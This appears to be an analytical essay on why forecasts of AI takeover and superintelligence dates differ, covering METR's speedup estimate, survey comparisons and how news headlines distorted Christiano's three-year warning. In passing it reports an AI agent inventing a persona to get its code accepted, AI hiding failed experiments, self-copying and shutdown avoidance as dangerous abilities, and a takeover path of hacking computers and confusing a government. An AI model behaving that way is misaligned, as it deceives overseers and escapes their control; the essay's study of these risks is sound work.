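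Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% on trust. One reason to trust it is that METR was not simply confirming its own prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone fit a single sudden jump with otherwise unchanged progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

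### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast, as Cotra shows in three steps.

Progress comes partly from extra computing power and partly from better algorithms, and AI assistance speeds up only the algorithms. Let *s* be the share of past progress that came from algorithms, and *k* the factor by which that part has sped up. For total progress to double,

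*s* × *k* + (1 − *s*) = 2

which makes *k* equal to 1 + 1/*s*. If algorithms accounted for half of past progress, they must now improve three times as fast. If they accounted for two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Since the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and they can't produce more of it by working faster. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms. Under that assumption, the pace of discovery in the standard economic formula rises with the square root of labor. To speed up discovery by a factor of *k*, researchers therefore have to work *k*² times as fast, which is between four and nine times.

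Finally, researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. After months of faster progress, the remaining ones take more work, so researchers need an even larger speedup to keep up the pace. Cotra roughly estimates that they would need a tenfold speedup. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more useful than having ten colleagues.

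Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR's criticisms of earlier staff surveys also apply to this report, and the calculation depends heavily on the second step. If labor counted for a third of the process instead of half, the required speedup would be the cube of *k*, between 8 and 27 times, even before the easy ideas ran out.

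Conversely, someone who is confident that Anthropic's researchers don't work ten times faster than they did without AI should doubt that AI has doubled the company's progress, and should look more closely at explanations like nostalgebraist's.

### From METR's estimate to 2027

The AI Futures Project's model needs to know how much AI is currently speeding up progress, so the team had to separate AI's contribution from the rest. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to imply a speedup of 1.7x due to AI. A reader can get close to this by taking 80% of the extra speed on the AECI index:

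1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. The speedup figure also put the world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after more than a year behind it.

The forecasters then estimated the arrival of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for the SAR |
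|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capability index adds to the speedup | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
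| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

The first method is the easiest to follow. It assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, which is well above the historical one, without accelerating further. On that assumption, AI reaches the level of an SAR in the second half of 2027. The earlier of the method's two dates uses the middle estimates, and the later one allows for uncertainty in them.

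For the last method, the team ran its existing model many times and discarded every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 was far from 1.7x. This is a normal way to update a forecast on new evidence, but in Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than one run in 25 had reached 1.7x by then. In the remaining runs, AI was improving unusually fast, so they reach the SAR very soon. The team might instead conclude that the model has an error that makes its other predictions unreliable too. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors and reached no strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2x in May, the forecast date for the SAR moved later.

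The agreement between the methods is encouraging but not as strong as it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. At the low end of METR's range, with progress only 1.3 times the old pace, AI's contribution would be

1 + 0.8 × (1.3 − 1) = 1.24

That would hardly be surprising, since Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR's range therefore includes both a result that fits earlier expectations and one that would justify even more alarm than the team expressed. The team based its forecast on the middle of the range.

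The largest gap in the evidence is in work other than coding. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A research director, by contrast, decides which of twenty vague ideas deserves a month of expensive experiments, and may not find out for a year whether she chose well. In preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but only on tasks where someone can check the answer.

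In August Halstead raised a related worry, that an AI's poor honesty or judgment might slow automation even when its technical skill is good enough. A company can't hand over its research to a system that hides failed experiments. He thought such problems were probably already reducing the measured speedups, in which case the trend includes them, but that they could become the main obstacle if honesty and judgment improve more slowly than everything else. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. However, the parts Anthropic redacted include METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

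Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They say the modeling may contain errors but doubt these would change the main conclusion. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

Mowshowitz also takes early dates seriously but is more cautious. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He thinks anyone who changed their mind dramatically because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing the same acceleration all along.

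## Finding out why the estimates differ

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Christiano told his Toronto audience that a takeover by November 2029 was "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. The eighteen-year gap doesn't measure any one difference between the forecasts, because they are about different events under different conditions, and different people made them three years apart.

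A reader can take such a gap to pieces in six steps:

1. Choose one deadline and find each side's probability for it. Probabilities are easier to split than years.
2. Convert both forecasts to the same event.
3. Remove the conditions, or apply the same ones to both.
4. Look for forecasts that both sides made at about the same time.
5. Find out how far groups of this kind differ when someone asks them the same question.
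6. Treat what remains as disagreement about AI, and look for evidence that bears on it.

### From 2047 and 2029 to a comparison

With the end of 2029 as the deadline, the researchers' curve gives about a 15% chance of HLMI. The curve is at 10% for 2027 and rises each year by about 2.9% of the remaining probability.

HLMI is a capability, though, and Christiano was talking about a takeover. AI Impacts also asked researchers to suppose that HLMI exists and to say how likely various long-run outcomes are. Grace and colleagues report that the average answer for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 9%. The researchers' implied chance of such an outcome from HLMI that arrives by 2029 is therefore

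15% × 9% = 1.4%

The 1.4% figure is rough. It may be too high, because the disaster could come long after 2029, or too low, because AI could become dangerous before it can do every task.

Then the condition. Christiano's only three-year figure without one is the 15% from his September statement.

| Step | Researchers | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| As people quote them | 50% by 2047 | 50% by November 2029 |
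| Same deadline | 15% | 50% |
| Same kind of event | 1.4% | 50% |
| No assumption that AI companies go as fast as possible | 1.4% | 15% |

Matching the events widens the gap. Dropping the condition removes 35 of the roughly 49 points between the two sides, or a little less if Christiano's estimate rose between September and November. The higher estimate is then about eleven times the lower one.

Part of that ratio comes from disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, and the rest from disagreement about what it will do afterwards. Christiano has not published an overall probability for superintelligence by 2029, so suppose it is 50%. His 15% then implies a 30% chance of takeover if superintelligence arrives by then. Both figures are about 3.3 times the researchers' (50% against 15%, and 30% against 9%), so the two disagreements contribute equally to the ratio. If his probability of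 arrival were 75% instead, the disagreement about arrival would account for a factor of five, and the disagreement about danger for a factor of only a little more than two.

People's views on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be are less closely linked than the public debate suggests. Among the 59 safety leaders in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in dates therefore account for about 6% of the differences in their risk estimates (the square of the correlation).

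### When people answered

The researchers answered in October 2023, the same month Christiano gave his own estimates in an interview with Patel. The summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* lists them as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The researchers' curve for HLMI, read the same way as before, gives about 18% by 2030 and 39% by 2040.

Three years ago, the man who now warns of a takeover gave roughly the same dates as the AI researchers did on average. The match may be partly luck, since the summary doesn't specify the event he was dating. But it fits with Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), which describes him as a longtime believer that the technology would take off fairly gradually and be made safe. Most of the present gap in arrival dates seems to have opened since 2023, a period in which he had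 evidence that the researchers had not seen when they answered.

The same evidence might also have moved the researchers, whose forecast date for HLMI became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Inviting people from more conferences did not cause that shift, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else. But AI Impacts did not compare the same individuals' answers in both years.

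The results are mixed for people who did answer twice. On average, LEAP's panelists raised their forecasts of AI's impact only slightly. The AI Futures Project's dates hardly changed in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then moved much earlier after METR's November report on Anthropic. No large group of ordinary researchers has published new dates since that report, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain in a new survey.

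The safety leaders gave 2033 for AGI, and LEAP's experts gave 2050. The two estimates were made only a few months apart, and hardly anything happened in between that could explain a seventeen-year difference.

### Who was asked

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median answers of 0.38% from superforecasters, 2% from experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% from AI experts, and 4.75% from specialists in existential risk generally. The highest median is about twelve times the lowest, although the wording and the year were the same for every group.

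The nuclear and biological experts had no special knowledge of AI, but their estimate was much closer to the AI experts' than to the superforecasters'. Working on catastrophes may lead people to see more ways for one to happen, or people who already expect catastrophes may be more likely to choose that work.

The same two explanations apply to AI safety. Worried people may go into safety work, in which case a survey of safety specialists mostly measures who joined, or people may become worried by studying the question, in which case the survey measures what they learned.

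An event at Harvard shows how strong the first effect can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the discussion began, the audience's median estimate of AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had answered a similar question with 5% in 2023. The organizers had added a phrase about unimpeded development, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, but much of the tenfold difference is probably due to who chose to attend.

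There is evidence for the second reading too. In AI Impacts' survey, people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of extremely bad outcomes. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. But we would also see both findings if worry came first, because worried people read more about what worries them. Surveys of safety leaders also miss people who studied the subject, decided the fears were overblown and moved on to other work.

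Christiano had worked on AI safety for years by 2023, and his forecast dates were still ordinary, which counts a little against the simple version of the first reading. To test that reading properly, researchers would ask students for forecasts before they choose a field and again five years later, including those who left.

People outside AI safety also give early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of its respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophic loss of control was at or above the level they could accept. Selection may have affected these results too. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), the project was a partnership with the Future of Life Institute,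 which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The remaining differences come from disagreement about AI. Some of that disagreement will persist even once the facts are known, because Murphy and colleagues found that differences between LEAP's experts account for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, while each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

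Christiano's early dates depend on AI research accelerating itself. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely such an acceleration was. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) defines it as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which is three times the earlier pace. The experts gave this a 20% chance and the superforecasters 8%.

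The organizers then asked everyone to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the original gap therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would become that good at research, which a test can settle. Other suppositions left more disagreement. When asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. There were only eighteen participants, so a few different answers could shift any of these medians substantially.

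A two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by January 2027. METR's November estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though on a different measure, so the company would have to speed up further almost immediately.

The researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, in a version where technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. But they gave only a 20% chance that global progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI.

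### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

The speed of the loop depends partly on whether AI's recent successes extend beyond tasks with clear answers. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. In the autumn of 2026, AI solved hundreds of open problems. Reinforcement learning requires a score, and software can check formal proofs millions of times, but people have to read a novel to score it.

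Someone who expects skill at long proofs to carry over to directing research can argue that both take planning, a sense for dead ends and the ability to notice one's own mistakes. A doubter can reply that a company can't cheaply train an AI on a research director's decisions, because it takes too long to find out whether each one was right. The best evidence would come from AI's results on projects with slow, ambiguous outcomes.

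An AI takeover would probably require both breaking into computers and keeping a hostile government confused for something like six months. Breaking into a computer is much easier to practice, because the attacker can check whether each attempt worked. Results in mathematics and coding can also be checked, so fast progress there is better evidence that AI will learn to break into computers than that it will learn to keep a government confused.

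### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known case that AI will change the world gradually is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer science professor Arvind Narayanan and his former doctoral student Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean a technology like electricity or the internet, so they can still predict large effects. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent.

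They separate several stages that people tend to treat as one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan uses coding as the example. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users make simple apps with it, and people and organizations adapt what they do to it only later. A model can do very well in tests and still make a poor product, so test scores are a bad guide to the later stages. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor pointed to radiologists, who are still in demand although AI was expected to replace them.

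Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion piece in September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They describe their view and the superintelligence view as rival worldviews, each of which can seem true by definition to those who hold it. They were also puzzled that their essay gained readers after people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and asked how reliable anyone's evidence can be if one product changes their view of where AI is heading. The same question applies to people who moved the other way because of one report in November 2026. The guide predates both the autumn's mathematics and METR's report. Narayanan and Kapoor will have to address both in their book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027, according to a summary of the guide.

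The argument has drawn several replies. *AI is not normal technology*, from 2026, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that's so, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. Patel's reply is better. In an essay he read on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025, under the heading "Economic diffusion lag is cope", he argued that AI that could do an employee's job would spread quickly, because it would be easier to bring into a company than a new person. On this view, slow adoption so far is a sign that the models still lack important abilities. Patel's point therefore weakens the slow-diffusion argument without supporting an early date.

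A stronger reply, for a takeover date, is that an AI company can use a new model on its own research the day the model is ready, without waiting for hospitals, courts or insurers. Slow diffusion could therefore delay the effects on jobs by decades while hardly delaying the loop that Christiano worries about. To justify later dates than his, a skeptic would need to show that something slows the research itself, such as a shortage of chips or experiments that take months however clever the researcher is.

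Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments should aim for resilience, and that drastic measures to control superintelligence will "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). So they and the people who issue warnings disagree partly about how much harm would come from acting on an early date that proves wrong, and they would still disagree about this even if they agreed on the probabilities.

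### Whether capable systems escape control

METR's small study also asked about four extreme events, using sudden swings in world energy consumption and disasters on the scale of COVID as stand-ins for upheaval. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts when asked to suppose that AI progress became three or even ten times as fast, but this did not close the gap. They disagreed here about what fast AI progress would do to the world, so better measurements of its speed won't do much to resolve the disagreement.

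The Forecasting Research Institute studied this disagreement in April and May 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. It brought together 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The institute found the concerned participants, all experts, through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

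Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the outcome:

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats humans in over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
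| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since both groups could summarize each other's arguments well.

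The two groups nearly agreed about whether very capable AI would exist this century. The skeptics thought centuries might then pass before it ran the world. They expected slow change, thought killing everyone would remain difficult, and trusted society to respond to danger. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics distrusted as a way to forecast.

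The institute counted only extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for a million years, so the table's figures aren't takeover forecasts. If AI seized power and kept eight billion people comfortable, Christiano would call that a takeover, but it would not count as a catastrophe under the institute's definition.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. But based on the participants' own probabilities, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap for a typical pair only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. This makes sense, because people who expected a future fact to bring them together would already have moved closer.

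The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The skeptics looked for lethal new technologies and for AI that caused harm while seeking power, while the concerned group looked mainly at progress in making AI safe. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability weren't strong cruxes for either group, so even many new mathematical proofs by AI might not have changed their estimates of catastrophe much. One of the more informative cruxes was whether people's own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks trust in peers' reasoning is a more likely explanation for this than a wish to fit in, but it could be either.

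Deadlock is not unusual in projects like this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that no one's had, and most of the rest said the answer was complicated.

The study is now more than three years old, and the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), reports on the same 2023 project. A related follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on questions that resolved by mid-2025. But it scored forecasts from the earlier tournament, so it doesn't show whether the 11 skeptics would still say 0.12% after seeing an AI agent invent a persona to get its code accepted.

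### Private information and incentives

Murphy and colleagues note that LEAP's forecasts are mostly far more conservative than AI company heads' claims that superintelligence is imminent. The company heads may have information the panel lacks, or they may have a commercial reason to make bold claims. Wladawsky-Berger quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing".

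Insiders use models that the public can't, and they see how much those models speed up their own work. But a six-month lead on the public should move an insider's forecast by about six months, unless what they see changes their view of the trend. The lead alone can't explain a seventeen-year gap. The redactions in METR's report matter so much because the hidden evidence is about whether AI is accelerating research, which could justify moving a forecast by a decade or more.

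Companies have reasons to make their products seem both powerful, to attract investors and staff, and safe, to reassure customers and regulators. When a chief executive announces that superintelligence is close and that the company has a plan for it, the announcement serves both purposes, so it is weak evidence for either claim. Christiano's request that companies stop improving their training algorithms while they fix their security is harder to explain as promotion for OpenAI, whose board he sits on. He has spent his career on AI safety, though, which gives him a personal reason to resist concluding that the problem is minor.

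Others have interests too. Safety organizations raise money more easily when donors are frightened. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book whose argument would look weak if AI advanced very rapidly next year. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits when people believe the danger is far away.

Funding doesn't explain much of the difference between the estimates. Open Philanthropy, which has long treated AI as a potential catastrophe, helped pay for both AI Impacts' survey and the 2023 collaboration. But those projects produced the 2116 date for full automation and the skeptics' 0.12%, two of the least alarming numbers in the debate.

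An insider's claim about an unreleased model is worth writing down with its date, because companies release many of their models within months, and anyone can then check whether the model does what the insider said.

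## Judging why early warnings get wide coverage

Few people heard Christiano speak in Toronto or read his September statement. Most people who know about his warning learned of it from a headline. Within four days of his first lecture, a Danish newspaper had printed a version that named a different speaker, described a different event and left out the uncertainty.

### From Toronto to Copenhagen

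Geoffrey Hinton hosted the lectures on three consecutive evenings from November 9. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the series presents leading AI safety researchers to the general public, in a downtown theatre and online. So the warning was aimed at the public and associated with a Nobel laureate from the start.

Hinton was due to meet EU leaders at an informal summit in Dublin on November 13. Before he went, he said he had been telling people to worry about machines getting smarter than us, perhaps within ten years. Then he heard at Christiano's lectures that it might happen in the next 18 months, which he found scary.

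The Telegraph previewed his appearance on November 12. The article's web address contains the words "godfather of ai to warn ministers it could kill three years" (such addresses usually leave out short words). The next day, Sanganee (2026) retold the story for the Danish tabloid B.T. in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*. In the headline, a Nobel-winning professor warns that "AI vil dræbe os om tre år" ("AI will kill us in three years").

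| Step | Who is warning | What happens | By when | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's lecture | Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
| Hinton's remark | Hinton, citing Christiano | Unclear, probably AI smarter than people | 18 months | Might |
| The Telegraph's web address | Hinton | AI kills | Three years | Could |
| B.T.'s headline | Hinton | AI kills "us" | Three years | Will |

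Christiano's name was gone by the time the story reached the Telegraph, which weakened his "high risk" to "could." The Danish version in B.T. left out even that, along with his 50/50 estimate and the condition attached to it. The coverage also changed the event he described. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in an AI takeover, but he also talked about what would be lost if we survived one.

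The three years in B.T.'s headline don't appear in the article, where Sanganee quotes only Hinton's ten years and his 18 months. The headline attaches Christiano's deadline to Hinton's name, and readers can't tell where the deadline came from without clicking through to the Telegraph. The article is otherwise much better than its headline, because Sanganee explains that Hinton is drawing on Christiano's lectures and writes that people *may* die *if* AI takes control.

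Wells did the same as the foreign press. He quotes the first lecture accurately and at length, but he put "AI will probably kill most of us" under his own title. That claim is stronger than Christiano's remark about most people's most likely cause of death.

Daily The Patriot in Pakistan ran the story on November 14 as *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026). The article attributes the three-year warning to Hinton and says Christiano "has also warned" of the same thing. This makes one man's forecast look like two experts agreeing. The article also says Hinton is about to speak in Dublin, although it was published a day after the summit, which suggests that someone was rewriting an older story. It ends by saying that these are potential risks, not certain events.

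Express News published *AI could wipe out humanity in 3 years* (2026), an Urdu article with an English page title, on the same day. The title omits a condition in the Urdu summary, which warns that superintelligent machines could soon be beyond human control if nobody controls them. That warning is close to a tautology, so leaving out the condition made little difference.

Other editors covered the Dublin summit without any of this. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) went online about an hour after B.T.'s story, and its headline includes no date or mention of death. An editor could evidently also print an alarming headline and keep the condition. Burne's report for the Irish Examiner after the meeting, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026), has a headline that continues "if artificial intelligence cannot be controlled".

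### What research on news selection can explain

These few headlines were picked because they form a chain, so they can't show what is typical. No published study seems to compare how often the press reports early dates with how often it reports median forecasts. To make that comparison, a researcher would have to list every forecast published in some period and count the articles about each. Until someone does, the belief that early dates get more than their share of attention rests on examples.

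The closest study to this question is *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), in which Brennen, Howard and Nielsen examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the people and organizations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT and doesn't look at forecast dates, but it suggests that AI coverage follows announcements by people connected to companies.

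Journalism scholars call the qualities that get a story into the news "news values". Harcup and O'Neill's 2017 list includes bad news, surprise, magnitude, drama, celebrity, conflict and the power elite. Hinton telling EU leaders that a member of OpenAI's board expects disaster soon has almost all of them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2050 date has little besides magnitude. Its experts are anonymous in the published median, they didn't gather at a live event, and the date is so far off that an editor has no reason to run the story right away.

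Negative wording also helps, though less than people tend to assume. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers. Because the story and the audience were the same, differences in clicks must come from the headline. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%.

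The 2.3% increase is relative to the click rate, not a rise of 2.3 percentage points. If 1,000 out of 100,000 people click on a headline, adding one negative word brings in about 23 more. That gain matters to a newspaper that publishes hundreds of stories a day, but it is far too small to explain why a story spreads worldwide. The experiments also compared headlines for stories that Upworthy had already decided to run. They help explain why an editor might prefer "kill" to "take over", but not why an editor chose Christiano's warning over a survey.

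When Robertson and colleagues sorted words by emotion, they found that sadness raised clicks slightly and fear lowered them slightly. This result counts against the usual claim that fear sells, at least for Upworthy's readers in the mid-2010s.

### Famous names and insiders

Hinton's fame explains the wide coverage better than the wording does. Christiano had given his three-year warning in public on Monday, and by Thursday the Telegraph was linking it to Hinton, who is better known. A forecast can spread because of a famous name even if that person didn't make it and may not think much of such numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Hinton's own estimate of the chance of doom as 10% to 20%, along with his comment to CNN that anybody who offers such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

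Insiders also attract attention because a chief executive who warns about his own company's product sounds as if he is confessing. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, calls the warnings of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "astonishing admissions". She wrote the piece for Channel 4 News just after the company had sold shares to the public. Such warnings make a good story both for readers who take them as candor and for those who take them as advertising.

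### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* shows how many people a forecast can reach when it is written in a format they want to read. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the host said that about a million people had visited the website in the first few weeks. Video versions got millions of views. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

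Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues made *AI 2027* (2025) vivid on purpose. In the introduction, they complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. They chose to be concrete, although this meant "depicting one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the motivation was to wake up the world.

Adding detail to a story lowers its probability but makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. They asked half of them for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked the other half for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension,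 but the analysts who were asked about it gave a probability more than three times as high.

*AI 2027* contains dozens of such details, including Chinese spies stealing an American model. Each one makes the scenario easier to picture, but the chance that all of them come true is tiny. The general claim that AI might take over AI research within a few years doesn't depend on any of them.

The title can also mislead readers about the forecast. AI 2027 came out on April 3, 2025, but its authors didn't add a front-page note "to prevent misunderstandings" until November 22. The note explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Most of the first million visitors had presumably come and gone by then. Even the sympathetic host at 80,000 Hours introduced the scenario as a path to AGI by 2027 and a takeover by 2030, which describes the story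 accurately but doesn't tell listeners how likely it is.

### What forecasters gain by standing apart

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), the economists Laster, Bennett and Geoum describe forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they earn when they turn out to be right. These forecasters give different forecasts even though they all have the same information and beliefs.

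An invented example shows why. Ten forecasters agree that an event has a 10% chance of happening by 2030, a 50% chance of happening between 2031 and 2050, and a 40% chance of happening later. Each must name one period, and those who are right share the publicity equally. If all ten name the middle period, each can expect

50% ÷ 10 = 5%

of the publicity. A forecaster who switches to "by 2030" will probably be wrong, but if she is right she has the attention to herself, so she can expect 10%. Others then have reasons to move as well. They stop when one forecaster has named the early period, five the middle one and four the late one, because each can then expect 10% and nobody gains by switching.

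The woman who says 2030 in this example believes exactly what the other nine forecasters do. The group as a whole isn't misleading, because one forecaster in ten gives the early date and that date has a one in ten chance of being right. The public is misled only if journalists interview her and ignore the rest.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum tested the idea on twenty years of forecasts of US economic growth. Forecasters whose employers had most to gain from publicity made the forecasts furthest from the average, although the average was more accurate than nearly all of them.

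These economists soon have to answer for a wild forecast, because growth figures come out every year. Someone who warns of an AI takeover by 2029 gets publicity right away, but the forecast isn't tested until three years later. This delay should make AI forecasters more tempted to stand out. Skeptics are tempted too, since a professor who tells reporters that superintelligence is impossible also stands out.

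There is no direct evidence that this incentive led to the 2026 warnings, and there is some evidence against it. Christiano's forecasts in 2023 were close to the average AI researcher's, so they were unlikely to attract attention. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo, whom the public associated with 2027, published a later date.

### Later dates in January, earlier dates in November

The press covered that later date widely, which suggests that journalists don't only want early ones. The Guardian and The Independent both ran the story in January 2026. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's post on X: "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". He put his own forecast at around 2030.

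Editors made this modest change sound much bigger. eWeek ran *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) under a line about a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who "Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". But the revised forecasts were for automated coding and other abilities, and the project had not published a median date for the end of humanity. The Independent reported that things were going more slowly, but it also retold the scenario's darker ending, in which AI wipes people out at the start of the next decade.

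By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his date for the Automated Coder earlier again, by more than a year, mainly because of new measurements. AI Futures Project subtitled the update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Anyone who had only read in January that he was backing down had outdated information within three months.

In November the team moved its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Croxton (2026) covered the shift toward earlier dates in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, written for Nextgov and Defense One, two sites about the US government and military. The headline continues that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" is fair because Christiano puts the chance at about one in three without a slowdown. The Chinese site 凤凰网 also kept "may" in its headline, and its article includes the forecast's condition that nobody deliberately slows development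 and a warning that METR's figure for AI's share of the speedup is a guess. This coverage was more careful than eWeek's coverage of the later dates in January.

Here the forecasters worded their claim less carefully than some of the journalists did. Lifland and colleagues subtitled their post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher will *likely* arrive in 2027 *if* there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A journalist who copied the subtitle accurately would still leave out both the probability and the condition.

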